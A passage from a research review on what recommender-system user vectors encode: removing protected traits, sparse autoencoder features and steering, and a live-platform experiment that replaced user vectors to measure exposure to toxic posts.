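| Music | Ordinary | 0.717 | 0.211 |
| Music | Adversarial | 0.609 | 0.206 |

Ranking quality fell by 4.5 per cent on films and 2.4 per cent on music. Ganhör and colleagues attribute this mainly to longer training, because gender fades from the vectors only after the quality of the recommendations has peaked. An ordinary model trained for equally long scored 0.591 on films and 0.206 on music, about the same as the adversarial one. A service would still lose this ranking quality unless it found a way to hide gender earlier in training.

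A 2024 extension, *Simultaneous Unlearning of Multiple Protected User Attributes From Variational Autoencoder Recommenders*, gives each trait its own adversary. Yu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *LEGO*, argue that several adversaries can push the model in conflicting directions. Their method starts from a trained model. For each trait, it shifts the user vectors to reduce their mutual information with that trait, which measures how much knowing the vector reduces uncertainty about the trait. It limits the size of the shift to protect the recommendations. It then takes a weighted average of the shifted versions of the vectors, with weights chosen to hide all the traits together.

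The table compares average changes over three data sets, three recommenders and different sets of traits.

| Method | Fall in attacker's balanced accuracy | Fall in NDCG |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 12.8% | 48.2% |
| One adversary per trait | 18.4% | 30.3% |
| Matching the groups' distributions | 20.8% | 5.6% |
| LEGO | 24.3% | 3.4% |

These falls are relative to the original accuracy, so a modest percentage fall can mean that the trait was almost completely removed. In one film experiment, LEGO cut the attacker's accuracy on gender from 71.3 to 51.2 per cent, a relative fall of 28 per cent, which left it almost at chance. The ranking of methods varies. When Yu and colleagues removed gender and age from another recommender on the same data, accuracy fell from 71.9 to 56.3 per cent with LEGO but to 46.7 per cent with adversaries.

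### Removal against a stronger probe

User vectors may encode a trait even when one attacker fails to infer it. Ganhör and colleagues' adversary fell close to chance on the film data, but new attackers consistently did better, so the vectors still contained information that the adversary had not detected.

In *Reproducibility Companion Paper*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025) repeated their earlier experiments on removing gender and tested each result with two attackers, a neural network and a method that combines many decision trees. The table shows AUC for a neural factorisation model trained on a million film ratings.

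| Removal method | Neural attacker | Tree-based attacker |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.833 | 0.794 |
| User-to-user | 0.652 | 1.000 |
| Distribution-to-distribution | 0.385 | 0.479 |
| Adversarial training | 0.544 | 0.531 |

The user-to-user method hid much of the information about gender from the neural attacker, but the tree-based attacker could then separate men from women perfectly, which it could not do before. This is probably because the method changes each vector according to the user's gender, and decision trees can detect that change. The method also reduced NDCG by 13 per cent. Adversarial training protected against both attackers on this data set, but not on a smaller film data set, where the neural attacker's AUC rose from 0.731 to 0.774.

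For privacy, an AUC of 0.385 is worse than 0.5, because an attacker can reverse every prediction and reach 0.615. Strucks and colleagues found an extreme case of this in BlurMe, which hides gender by adding ratings typical of the opposite sex. With 10 per cent extra ratings, the classifier's accuracy fell from 80.2 to 2.5 per cent, so anyone who knew about the method could reverse the predictions and be right 97.5 per cent of the time. The protection was also fragile. When Strucks and colleagues rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1, their classifier still scored 70 per cent on the altered data.

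More recent tests often still use a simple attacker. *FedAU2* (2025), a method for recommenders trained across many users' devices, assumes an attacker who knows the traits of a fifth of the users and trains a network with one hidden layer. This threat is realistic, but a recommender that withstands it could still reveal users' traits to an attacker using other methods.

An attacker may not need the vectors to infer a user's traits. Two 2026 papers, *Multi-Scenario User Profile Construction via Recommendation Lists* and *Inferring Sensitive Attributes from Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, study attacks that use the recommended items instead. Hiding a trait in the vectors does little to protect users if their recommendations still reveal it.

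### When a trait is bound up with taste

Some of this leakage is unavoidable if recommendations are to stay accurate. Suppose 60 of 100 women and 20 of 100 men like true crime. From a vector that records only this taste, a probe can predict "female" for everyone who likes true crime and "male" for everyone else. It will be right for 60 women and 80 men, or 70 per cent of users, even though the vector contains no other information about gender.

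To hide gender completely, the model would have to predict that equal shares of women and men like true crime. If it predicts this for 40 women and 40 men, it misses at least 20 women who like true crime and wrongly includes at least 20 men who don't. Any other equal share also produces at least 40 errors among the 200 users. Removing gender completely must therefore reduce accuracy on any taste that differs between the groups.

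*Making Alice Appear Like Bob* (2024) argues that with random noise added to protect privacy, attackers can still infer a trait from recommendations if ordinary behaviour correlates with it. Beattie and colleagues likewise doubt that anyone could remove gender entirely from podcast vectors, given how much men's and women's listening habits differ.

This argument is consistent with the small drops in ranking quality found in some experiments. The experiments often removed only part of the gender information, and most differences in taste are between people of the same gender, so a model can keep those differences. Overall ranking scores can also hide a larger loss in the few genres where women and men differ most.

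### Inference, reliance and harm

The experiments above mostly show that someone can infer a trait from the vectors. Whether the model relies on the trait and whether this harms anyone are separate questions.

If gender is an input, researchers can directly test whether a recommender relies on it by changing a user's stated gender, keeping the history the same and comparing the recommendations. Beattie and colleagues propose building such counterfactual users in future work. They measured associations between vectors, so their study does not show how removing gender changed anyone's podcast recommendations.

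If gender is not an input, a man and a woman with the same history and the same other data look identical to the model. It can't treat them differently except by chance. It may still use a direction that correlates with gender, and researchers could test this by removing the direction c (of length 1) from a user's vector:

new p = p − (p · c)c

A change in the recommendations would show that the direction affects them but, as with violence in films, it would not show whether the cause is the attribute itself or a taste correlated with it.

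A model's reliance on a trait such as gender can be harmless or even useful, as when someone who likes true crime gets more of it. Beattie and colleagues see the harm in recommendations that push people towards stereotyped habits they might not otherwise adopt. New users are more exposed to this than users with long histories, because the model has little other information about them. Showing such harm would require evidence of what people would have listened to under another system.

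Inferring a trait can also do harm even if the recommender doesn't use it. Kosinski and colleagues warn that revealing a prediction of someone's sexual orientation or politics could endanger that person, even if the prediction is wrong. An outsider who obtained the vectors could cause this harm.

Unlike gender, a taste for toxic posts is itself a pattern of engagement. But a probe that uses user vectors to predict who will share toxic posts could still succeed by detecting age or gender, if young men share more of them. Researchers would need to test whether the probe also works among users of the same age and gender. They would also need to remove the direction it uses from the user vectors and check whether the feed then shows those users fewer toxic posts.

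## Experiments that decompose the vectors into sparse features

Unlike a probe, which finds only attributes that a researcher has labelled, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns without labels. It rewrites each vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers then look at the items or users that score highest on each direction to work out what it represents. They hope to find monosemantic features, which each respond to one concept that a person can name. The method became popular for studying language models, and several groups have since applied it to recommenders.

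### How a sparse autoencoder works

The network has two layers. From a vector u, the encoder calculates one activation for each of n features:

z = ReLU(Wu + b)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so each feature is either absent or present in some amount. The decoder then adds up the dictionary's directions d₁ to dₙ in those amounts:

û = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₙdₙ

Training adjusts W, b and the directions to minimise, over all the vectors,

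loss = ‖u − û‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty that grows in proportion to the total activation, so the network learns to use few features for each vector. Designers usually fix the length of each direction at 1. Otherwise the network could reduce the penalty just by lengthening the directions and shrinking the activations.

Suppose a dictionary for two-dimensional vectors contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The network can rebuild the vector (0.6, 0.8) exactly from 0.6 of the first direction and 0.8 of the second, with a total activation of 1.4, or from 1.0 of the third direction alone. Both reconstructions have zero error, so training favours the single feature, which has the lower penalty. Without the third direction, the network would have to represent this taste as a mixture of two others. The dictionary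 therefore usually contains more directions than the vector has dimensions, since overlapping attributes (superposition) can outnumber the dimensions.

Rotating all the recommender's vectors doesn't change the features, because a dictionary rotated in the same way gives the same activations and loss. The main objection to naming single dimensions therefore doesn't apply to these features. This is only approximately true if engineers first rescale each dimension separately, as they did in several of the experiments below.

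Two variants of the sparse autoencoder recur in the research. A TopK autoencoder keeps only the k largest activations and sets the rest to zero. A Matryoshka autoencoder, named after the nesting dolls, is trained to rebuild the vector from its first few features alone, then from a larger set that includes them, and so on. The early features therefore tend to be broad and the later ones narrow.

### Recovering 75 known modes

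Nobody knows the correct features of a real recommender, so Kozaczuk and colleagues first tested the method on 100,000 invented shoppers. They gave each one two to six of 75 behavioural modes, such as "dog lover". A language model wrote the purchase histories, in which 5 to 20 per cent of orders were unrelated to the shopper's modes.

In the first test, each shopper's vector was the average of text embeddings of the product names, compressed to 16 to 128 numbers. The autoencoder had 300 features. A mode counted as recovered if some direction in the dictionary had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the mode's average vector. PCA recovered at most 9 per cent of the modes at any vector length, because its directions must be at right angles to each other and the modes' directions are not. K-means, which sorts shoppers into clusters and uses the cluster centres as directions, recovered about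 80 per cent.

The second test is closer to a real recommender. Kozaczuk and colleagues trained a transformer on the purchase sequences, so its 256-number vectors came from behaviour rather than text. They also tried independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for directions along which the vectors vary independently.

| Method | Modes recovered | Match with shoppers' true mixtures | Typical correlation of a feature with its mode |
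|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 97% (73 of 75) | 0.58 | 0.28 |
| SAE, similar features merged | 95% | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| ICA | 59% | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| K-means | 52% | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| PCA | 0% | 0.25 | 0.17 |

In 256 dimensions, 300 random directions would almost never come this close to even one mode, so chance does not explain the 73. When the transformer had only 64 dimensions, fewer than the number of modes, the autoencoder still recovered 71 per cent of the modes, while ICA recovered none.

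The last column shows a less favourable result, feature splitting, in which several features share one mode. The sparsity penalty can encourage this when the dictionary is large, because separate features for different groups of dog lovers may need less total activation than one feature for all of them. Merging features that pointed in similar directions nearly doubled the typical correlation, but it remained lower than with ICA. The simulation favoured ICA because it drew the modes almost independently, as ICA assumes. The 73 of 75 result therefore shows that the dictionary contained nearly all the right directions, but not that each feature measured one mode.

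The simulation also assumes that people are mixtures of modes. It shows that the method can find modes when they exist, but real users may not have them.

### Random dictionaries that score almost as well

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) question whether good scores show that an autoencoder has found anything. They trained autoencoders on the internal vectors of language models and compared them with versions in which one part stayed random. One version froze the dictionary's directions at their random starting values, and a milder one let each direction move by at most about 37 degrees.

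| Measure | Trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance reconstructed | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability, scored automatically | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Predicting known concepts from a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Making targeted edits | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The simulation had 3,200 true features in 100 dimensions, some common and many rare. Three of the four autoencoder designs reconstructed about 71 per cent of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, almost exclusively the most frequent ones. The fourth, a TopK autoencoder, recovered 43 per cent.

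The milder baseline is less random than it sounds, because in a space of thousands of dimensions, training can improve a direction a good deal without moving it more than 37 degrees. The comparison still shows that high interpretability scores are weak evidence that a dictionary is correct.

Kozaczuk and colleagues reply that the problem depends on how much wider the dictionary is than the vector. On their simulated shoppers, the milder baseline performed about as well as the trained autoencoder only for the shortest vectors, which have 16 dimensions to the dictionary's 300 features, a ratio of almost 19 to one. Korznikov and colleagues used a ratio of 32 to one, while Kozaczuk and colleagues used four to one in their experiments on real shoppers and film viewers. The reply is reasonable, but it rests on the simulation, since they did not run the random baseline on their real data.

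### Concepts found in matrix factorisation

*Extracting Interaction-Aware Monosemantic Concepts in Recommender Systems* (Arviv, Elisha and colleagues, 2025) adapted the loss to recommenders. If an item's rebuilt vector is wrong by e, the predicted score for a user with vector p changes by p · e. An error at right angles to every user's vector changes no predicted scores, while an equally large error along a direction in which tastes differ can reorder many lists, yet the ordinary reconstruction error is the same for both.

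They therefore passed the rebuilt user and item vectors through the original recommender, which they kept frozen, and added a second term to the loss:

reconstruction loss = α‖u − û‖² + β × (average squared change in predictions)

The average covers a random sample of user–item pairs. When β was zero, the recommendations from the rebuilt vectors were a poor match for the original recommendations. A very large β made the features less sparse, and their top items had less in common.

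The experiments covered matrix factorisation and a neural recommender, trained on a million MovieLens ratings and on listening data from Last.fm. GPT-4.5 named each feature from the items that activated it most, and Arviv and colleagues checked the names against recorded genres. For matrix factorisation, the table shows how many of a feature's top films had the matching genre label.

| Feature | Top 10 films | Top 50 films |
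|---|---|---|
| Comedy | 100% | 100% |
| Horror | 100% | 100% |
| Science fiction | 100% | 100% |
| Drama | 100% | 98% |
| Children's | 90% | 88% |
| Action | 90% | 60% |
| Crime | 80% | 52% |

Other features responded to films from one period, such as action films of the 1990s. One feature responded to popularity, as expected in a factorisation without bias terms.

These are strong results for features learned without labels, but they cover only the top of each list. A comedy feature can have 50 comedies at the top and still miss most of the comedies in the catalogue. The autoencoder's dictionaries were also unusually small, with 22 features for the 20-dimensional film vectors and 70 for the 100-dimensional music vectors. It could hardly separate more attributes than the vectors had dimensions, so the experiment is better evidence about finding readable axes than about undoing superposition.

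In *Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems*, Alfasi, Rzezak and Schechter (2026) applied a Matryoshka autoencoder with 50 features to a 20-dimensional factorisation of Amazon fashion purchases. Claude Opus 4.5 named each feature from its top 25 products. Features 0 to 21 received broad names such as "Clothing, Shoes & Jewelry", and features 36 to 49 received the most specific names. Alfasi and colleagues take this as evidence that the factorisation contains a hierarchy of concepts.

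The naming instructions could have produced part of this pattern, because they required the language model to add a more specific subtype whenever a name resembled an earlier one. If the model named the features in order, later features would have received narrower names whatever they contained. However, the average similarity between a feature's top products, which is calculated from the factorisation's own vectors and doesn't depend on names, also rose from about 0.08 for the first features to as much as 0.20 for later ones. The narrowing is therefore probably not just an effect of the instructions.

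The two measures can give different results for the same feature. Feature 3 had a clear name, women's clothing, but one of the lowest similarity scores. Its top products belonged to the same category but were not close together in the factorisation.

### Genres, anime and *Star Wars* in other recommenders

In *Sparse Autoencoders for Sequential Recommendation Models*, Klenitskiy, Vasilev and colleagues (2025) studied a transformer that predicts the next film a MovieLens user will rate. For each of 19 genres, they found the sparse feature whose activation correlated best with the genre label. The average correlation was 0.44, compared with 0.20 for the best single dimension of the transformer's own vectors. The correlation was 0.71 for horror, 0.64 for science fiction and 0.44 for comedy. The comedy feature was active for only 55 per cent of the comedies in users' histories.

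Single dimensions are an easy baseline to beat. The comparison also favours the autoencoder, because its best feature is chosen from 2,048, while the transformer has only 64 dimensions. A linear probe trained on the genre labels had an average correlation of 0.7, so much of the information about genre was in the vectors, but no single sparse feature captured it.

The decomposition was not very sparse either. On average, 102 features were active at once, so describing each vector took more numbers than the 64 it contained. The dictionary was 32 times as wide as the vector. Random dictionaries did well on language models at the same ratio, but Klenitskiy and colleagues did not test one.

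Still, some features matched recognisable categories, even though the network had received no information about language or genre. One was active for Japanese anime but mostly inactive for other animation, and another picked out films in languages other than English. The splitting problem appeared in real data with the *Star Wars* films, where one feature covered the series and others were active almost entirely for *Episode I* or *Episode IV*. Many features were tied to one popular film in this way. Such a feature has a clear meaning, but it only identifies a film and doesn't explain why people like it.

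*From Knots to Knobs* (Spišák, Peška and colleagues, 2026) uses two recommenders, a variational autoencoder and a simpler model called ELSA. ELSA is close to matrix factorisation because it adds up the vectors of the items in a user's history. The rebuilt 1,024-dimensional vectors kept 94 per cent of ELSA's ranking quality with 32 active features per user, and 87 per cent with eight.

To name the features, Spišák and colleagues compared each feature's activations with the tags that MovieLens users had given the films. Tags such as "Quentin Tarantino", "Monty Python" and "Jim Carrey" activated a distinctive set of features, while "boring" activated nearly the same ones as the average tag. This is partly because all Monty Python films have much the same audience, whereas people call films of every kind boring. One feature was the best match for "Ralph Fiennes", "Anthony Hopkins", "FBI" and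 "Hannibal Lecter", which all apply to the same few films.

A designer can also make the recommender sparse from the start. *Efficient Learning of Sparse Representations from Interactions* (Vančura and Alves, 2026) does this with ELSA, making its vectors up to ten times smaller with no loss of accuracy, or 100 times smaller with a 2.5 per cent loss. The active dimensions sort the items into readable groups. The recommender calculates with these sparse features directly, so they cannot be artefacts of a second network.

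### Steering recommendations

Researchers test whether a recommender uses a feature by changing it and checking whether the recommendations change, which they call steering. In a model based on dot products, adding an amount a of the direction d to a user's vector changes the score of an item q by a(d · q), so the items furthest along d gain the most. If horror films lie along d, steering must bring more horror films, whether or not the feature affected the user's original list. It is more informative to measure how large a change is needed and what else it affects.

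Klenitskiy and colleagues set one feature to a chosen value in the transformer, which does more than compute a dot product. Raising the science-fiction feature to 2 added several science-fiction films to one user's ten recommendations. Raising it to 5, above nearly all naturally occurring values, filled the list with science-fiction films, many of which were also action films or thrillers, like those in the original list. Across all users, changes of less than 2 usually reduced ranking quality by less than 10 per cent, and changes of more than 5 could reduce it much more.

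Steering also showed that correlation alone would have given one feature a misleading name. In a second transformer, the feature that correlated best with Westerns had a correlation of only 0.16. When the researchers increased this feature, the share of war films rose sharply and the share of Westerns hardly changed.

A simple baseline did about as well as the autoencoder. Klenitskiy and colleagues steered with the direction of a linear probe (a concept activation vector) and got very similar results for science fiction, action and fantasy. The probe worked better for children's films and the autoencoder for Westerns. The autoencoder has the advantage of needing no labels for training, but the researchers still used genre labels to choose which feature to change.

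Spišák and colleagues first scaled a user's activations z so that they added up to 1, and then mixed in the chosen feature j:

new z = (1 − α)z + α × (1 for feature j, 0 for all others)

One user's history was mainly classic Hollywood films and musicals. Steering with the "love story" feature at α = 0.15 added *Titanic* but also *Casablanca* and *The Sound of Music*, which fitted the user's existing taste. Across all users, mild steering worked for ELSA. It largely failed for the variational autoencoder, because the same features were the best match for many different tags. The researchers chose the theme to steer towards from each user's held-out films, so the test does not show that steering helps when nobody knows what the user wants next.

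Arviv and colleagues changed an item's vector instead of a user's. They raised one feature in Bob Dylan's vector until he appeared among the top 30 recommendations for people who listened mainly to metal, contemporary pop or electronic music. They report similar interventions to promote children's films to users under 18 and to suppress horror films for sensitive viewers. The Dylan example shows how much control a platform has over recommendations by editing vectors alone. The experiment did not test whether these listeners would enjoy his music.

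The effect was weakest in the fashion recommender. Alfasi and colleagues picked six features with names related to women's products and scaled them for 50 users. At baseline, 53 per cent of the top 50 recommendations were women's products. Multiplying the features by 1.5 raised the share to 54 per cent, and halving them lowered it to 52. Each change amounts to about 25 of the 2,500 recommendations. The researchers did not scale six random features for comparison. Some of the changes fit the names, as halving the features reduced the number of bras and other lingerie and increased the number of jeans. One reason for the small effect may be that the autoencoder learned its dictionary from item vectors but was applied to users.

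### Finding users from a description

Kozaczuk and colleagues used the features to search for people. Their main data set contains 1.8 million purchases by 5,027 Americans. For each six-month period, they reduced each person's purchase counts by category to 128 numbers. They then trained an autoencoder with 512 features, of which about 23 were active at a time. One language model named every feature from its top users. A second language model scored each name's relevance to a query such as "new parents", and the system ranked people by their activations on the relevant features.

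The measure is lift, which is the share of group members among the n highest-ranked people divided by their share among everyone, where n is the number of people in the group. The text baseline in the table compares the query with the names of the categories a person bought from.

| Method | Two life events | Six shopping interests |
|---|---|---|
| SAE | 5.30 | 1.93 |
| ICA | 4.75 | 1.86 |
| K-means | 4.29 | 1.85 |
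| Text baseline | 2.13 | 1.39 |

The figure of 5.30 is the average of the lifts for two events that people had reported in a survey. About 5.2 per cent had recently become parents and 21.5 per cent had moved house. A perfect ranking of movers would have a lift of only 4.65, so the lift for new parents must have been at least 5.95. If the ranking of movers was no worse than chance, the lift for new parents was at most 9.6. On that assumption, between about 31 and 50 per cent of the 226 people ranked highest as new parents were new parents.

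The autoencoders' lead over ICA depends on which language model names the features. When Kozaczuk and colleagues replaced Claude Sonnet 4.6 with Llama 3.3 70B for one trained autoencoder, the lead on life events shrank from 0.32 to about 0.03. Repeating the relevance scoring alone could change a result by up to 0.09. Llama also gave almost every name the same high confidence, so filtering by confidence could not remove bad names.

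On MovieLens, the autoencoder was compared with K-means across 32 queries, using vectors from two transformers. The autoencoder had a lift of 2.53 with the first transformer and 2.38 with the second, while K-means had 2.16 and 2.41. Neither difference was statistically significant. The autoencoder gave a score to about 98 per cent of the people who fitted a query, compared with 81 to 85 per cent for K-means, and its features overlapped less. Someone who only wants to find an audience may do nearly as well with K-means, which is much simpler.

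### Sensitive traits become easier to find and to remove

New parenthood is private information, and the search found many new parents even though nobody had trained the vectors or the autoencoder on survey answers. Kozaczuk and colleagues warn that named features make such inferences easier. An attacker would need the vectors and the purchase histories of some example users, but would not need a list of people known to have the trait, as the probes that infer gender or politics do.

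The method is less accurate for broader traits. In a test on 14 groups defined by age, gender and occupation, the film features reached an average AUC of 0.58 to 0.60, compared with 0.5 for guessing. A probe trained on labels would probably do much better.

Named features can also help protect sensitive information. An engineer who reads through the dictionary may find a sensitive feature that nobody had thought to look for, and can then set it to zero. Adversarial training removes some information about gender from ordinary dense vectors, so Kozaczuk and colleagues go too far in saying that such protection is impossible with them. The dictionary adds a way to discover a sensitive trait without labels.

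However, deleting one feature may not remove the trait, because the trait can be spread over several features and can still be inferred from related tastes. None of these studies removed a feature and then tested whether a newly trained probe could still infer the trait.

### Comedy, humour and toxicity

Several of the autoencoders learned a feature for the comedy genre. That genre includes romantic comedies, family films and satire, and someone can like romantic comedies for the romance. The comedy feature that Arviv and colleagues found in matrix factorisation shows that comedies share an audience to some extent, but not whether that audience watches for the jokes, or what kind of joke it likes. The team's other comedy features are specific to a period, such as the 1990s.

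The Monty Python and Jim Carrey tags come closer to particular styles of humour. But each refers to a small group of films with the same performers, so a feature for those films could respond to the performers' fans. Kozaczuk and colleagues' queries included "slapstick and physical comedy", British comedy and the screwball comedies of the 1930s and 1940s. They counted someone as a slapstick fan after three films from a list that included *Airplane!* and *The Naked Gun*. They report only averages over all the queries, so it is unclear how well the features identified these audiences.

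A researcher could separate humour from genre by collecting people's judgements of how funny each film is and checking whether a feature follows those judgements within comedies alone and within dramas alone, but none of these studies did so.

None of these studies reports a feature for toxicity either. Their data covered films, music and purchases, which include little that resembles an abusive post. Even on a social platform, an autoencoder could easily miss such a feature, because toxic posts are usually a small minority and most designs in the simulation by Korznikov and colleagues recovered only the most frequent features. A probe trained on toxicity labels would be a more sensitive test, as probes were for film genres.

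A feature that appears to represent a taste for toxic posts might only measure how much someone uses the platform, because heavy users see and share more of everything. Kozaczuk and colleagues had this problem with films, so they compared the top users of each feature with other people who had watched equally many films. They renamed a feature "heavy-watcher engagement axis" if the two groups had the same tastes. A study of toxicity would need the same comparison between people who engage with equally many posts.

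## A field experiment that replaced users' vectors on a live platform

Kalra tested a recommender's vectors by replacing them rather than probing or decomposing them. Working with an Indian social media company, she had the vectors of about 2 million users replaced with random ones and recorded what those users then saw and shared. If the original vectors were making the recommender show more toxic posts to some users and fewer to others, replacing them should stop this.

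The company appears in the paper under the pseudonym TipTop. It has almost 200 million monthly users, and its app resembles TikTok. The app opens on a "trending" feed of texts, images and videos, most of them made by influencers. Users rarely follow each other and use the app largely to find things to forward on WhatsApp, such as good-morning greetings and religious images. Politics is the least popular genre, but much of the political content is harmful.

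Kalra writes in her description of TipTop's algorithm that latent features might represent "affinity for characteristics such as humorous or toxic content", and that in general they are "not human-interpretable". The remark only illustrates what an embedding is, as the paper never examines an individual feature.

Kalra reported 5 million users in a November 2024 draft of the paper and 8 million in the March 2025 version, with the same headline percentages. The detailed figures below come from the March 2025 version. In the abstract of a talk in Oxford, *Algorithmic Drivers of Online Behaviour*, Kalra (2026) gives the study a new title and a different explanation of its main result. Her April 2026 CV (Kalra) still lists it as a working paper.

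### How the vectors were replaced

TipTop ranked its feed with a field-aware factorisation machine. For about 6 million control users, nothing changed. For each treated user, the system put a random vector in place of the learned one and drew a new one every day. If μ is the average of the control users' vectors, the spread of those vectors is

σ² = average of ‖pᵤ − μ‖²

and the replacement is a random point in a ball with centre μ and radius 2σ².

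Whether the result is close to the average user's vector, as Kalra describes it, depends on the scale of the model. A typical real user is a distance σ from the average. In many dimensions, nearly all of a ball's volume is close to its surface, so a typical replacement is about 2σ² from the average. If σ is 0.1, the replacements are five times closer to the average than real users are. If σ is 1, they are twice as far away. Either way, a treated user's vector is no longer connected to that user's history.

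Suppose user A has the vector (0.8, 0.2) and user B has (0.2, 0.8), while an insulting post is at (1, 0) and a greeting is at (0, 1). The ordinary feed puts the insult first for A and the greeting first for B. After the replacement, A might get (0.55, 0.45) one day and (0.4, 0.6) the next, and so might B. The order of the posts on a given day is then random, and over a month A and B should see much the same mix. Rotating all the vectors together would not change the rankings, so the experiment works even if no single dimension has a meaning.

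The analysis covers people who used the app in Hindi and had viewed at least 200 posts in December 2022. That left 231,814 users, of whom 63,041 were treated. The users had agreed to such tests by accepting the terms of service, but did not know they were in one. The treatment lasted from 10 February 2023 to the end of the year, but the published results cover only the first month.

To measure toxicity, Kalra extracted the Hindi text of about 20 million posts and scored it with Perspective, a classifier developed at Google. Scores run from 0 to 1, and she counted a post as toxic if it scored above 0.2.

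### Results for the average user

The table shows averages per user for the first month.

| Measure | Control | Treated | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours on the platform | 7.1 | 4.6 | −35% |
| Posts viewed | 247 | 211 | −14% |
| Toxic posts viewed | 18.8 | 13.8 | −27% |
| Toxic proportion of posts viewed | 7.4% | 6.8% | −0.64 points |
| Posts shared | 18.4 | 12.0 | −35% |
| Toxic posts shared | 0.47 | 0.38 | −20% |
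| Toxic posts shared per toxic post viewed | 0.040 | 0.047 | +18% |

The 27 per cent fall in toxic views is the best-known result, but it is weaker evidence about the vectors than it seems. People who find a feed dull view fewer posts of every kind, including toxic ones, and treated users viewed 14 per cent fewer posts overall. With an unchanged mix of posts, that alone would have cut toxic views from 18.8 to 16.1, about half of the total fall.

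The toxic proportion of what people viewed is more informative, because scrolling less does not by itself lower it. For the average user it dropped by 0.64 percentage points, or about 9 per cent. At most about 0.05 points of this drop is an artefact, which arises because Kalra counts the toxic proportion as zero for anyone who left the platform, and random feeds raised the proportion of users who left from 3.0 to 3.6 per cent.

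Even this figure does not isolate the effect of toxicity, because the random feeds differed in other ways. Treated users saw posts with between half and two-thirds fewer views, likes and shares than the posts control users saw. Kalra had thought that vectors near the average might favour widely liked posts, and attributes the opposite result to the random vectors being unlike any real user's. Another possible explanation is that TipTop's post vectors encode popularity, as item vectors do in models without item biases, so a random user vector can point away from popular posts. If popular posts tend to be more toxic, some of the 0.64 points could be due to popularity.

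### The gap between heavy and light viewers

A model can promote toxic posts equally to everyone without a latent feature for toxicity, so an average across users can't show whether the vectors encoded differences in taste. This makes the comparison between users the more important result.

Kalra divided users into five groups by the proportion of toxic content in their feeds in December 2022. In the table, the figures for treated users are the control figures plus the estimated effects.

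| Toxic proportion of feed in December | Toxic views: control | Toxic views: treated | Toxic proportion of views: control | Toxic proportion of views: treated | Toxic proportion of posts shared: treated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 9.6 | 12.9 | 5.0% | 6.1% | 1.2% |
| Second | 15.0 | 15.8 | 6.0% | 6.4% | 1.4% |
| Third | 21.2 | 16.2 | 7.0% | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| Fourth | 28.0 | 18.8 | 8.3% | 7.0% | 2.0% |
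| Highest fifth | 37.6 | 19.0 | 10.8% | 7.8% | 2.4% |

The heaviest viewers of toxic posts saw 49 per cent fewer of them, down from 38 a month. The lightest viewers saw about 13 instead of 10. Popularity cannot easily explain these opposite changes, because a general shift towards less popular posts should have moved both groups in the same direction.

Under the ordinary algorithm, the proportion of toxic posts users saw differed by 5.8 percentage points between the top and bottom groups. With random vectors, the gap was 1.7 points, about 70 per cent smaller. Natural drift towards the average doesn't explain this reduction, since it would affect control users just as much. The user vectors, taken together, were therefore responsible for most of the difference between the groups.

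The gap should have disappeared if the vectors had been its only source. Some of it remained, and the figures do not show why. An FFM normally gives each user several vectors and may also use inputs such as age or location. The paper describes a single vector per user, so other personalised inputs may have remained in use. The pool of posts available for ranking may also have been personalised already. In *Algorithmic Drivers of Behavior on Social Media*, the public registration of the trial, Kalra (2023) planned to draw posts at random from a set of "candidate" posts, whereas the later paper refers to the entire stock of posts in the user's language. Kalra also planned to assign whole neighbourhoods and villages to treatment, not individual users, so the design clearly changed after registration.

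The results by group also cast doubt on the explanation in the 2026 abstract, where Kalra writes that the 27 per cent fall was "mainly due to reduced platform usage by users with higher interest in such content". In the March 2025 figures, the top group viewed 23 per cent fewer posts, which alone would have reduced their toxic views from 38 to 29. The change in the mix of posts reduced them further, to 19, so for these users the mix mattered at least as much as usage. However, the 2026 version may use revised estimates, and the five groups seem to leave out some less active people, since they average 291 posts viewed, against 247 for the whole sample.

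### Whether the algorithm had found a real taste

The vectors sent more toxic posts to some people, but this does not prove that those people wanted them. A feed could start showing someone toxic posts by mistake and continue because that person keeps scrolling. The random feeds help here because they gave people with different histories nearly the same posts to choose from, a point Kalra does not dwell on.

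The last column of the table shows that toxic posts made up 2.4 per cent of what treated users in the top group shared and 1.2 per cent of what those in the bottom group shared. Their feeds differed much less proportionally, at 7.8 and 6.1 per cent toxic. The groups are based on what the algorithm had shown users two months earlier, so its earlier choices predicted what they shared once it no longer chose posts for them. The ordinary feed had apparently reflected a real difference between users.

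TipTop's algorithm optimises for the time people spend on the platform, so it need not have learned this from sharing. A person may linger over an abusive post without wanting to send it to relatives on WhatsApp. In the control group, toxic posts made up 7.6 per cent of views but only 2.6 per cent of shares, so people shared them at about a third of the rate of posts in general.

Kalra puts more weight on the 18 per cent rise in the rate at which users shared the toxic posts they saw. The rise was largest in the top group, whose rate went from 0.034 to 0.050. She concludes that people seek out what they like when the feed stops providing it. Treated users searched more, which could raise the measured rate because her count of shares includes posts found by searching and her count of views does not. But those posts were only 0.004 per cent of shared posts, so she accepts that searching is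 unlikely to explain the result. Another possibility is that people share a limited number of toxic posts, whether they see 19 or 38. The rate would then rise when the supply fell, even if nobody looked harder for toxic posts.

To explain these patterns, she builds a model in which each user has a fixed taste p, the proportion of toxic posts that the user would ideally share. The proportion that the user actually shares is

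s = q^θ × p^(1−θ)

where q is the toxic proportion of the feed and θ measures how far the feed influences the user. Her estimate of θ is 0.16, so a 1 per cent cut in exposure lowers toxic sharing by 0.16 per cent. In this model people view most when the feed matches their taste, and an algorithm that maximises viewing therefore sets q equal to p.

This is not evidence that the algorithm learns a taste for toxicity, because the model assumes that the algorithm can find p and choose q accordingly, and the estimate of θ relies on p and q having been equal before the experiment. That equality also fits the data poorly. It implies that people share toxic posts in the proportion in which they see them, but toxic posts were 7.4 per cent of the average control user's views and 1.5 per cent of the average user's shares.

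### Toxicity, or something that goes with it

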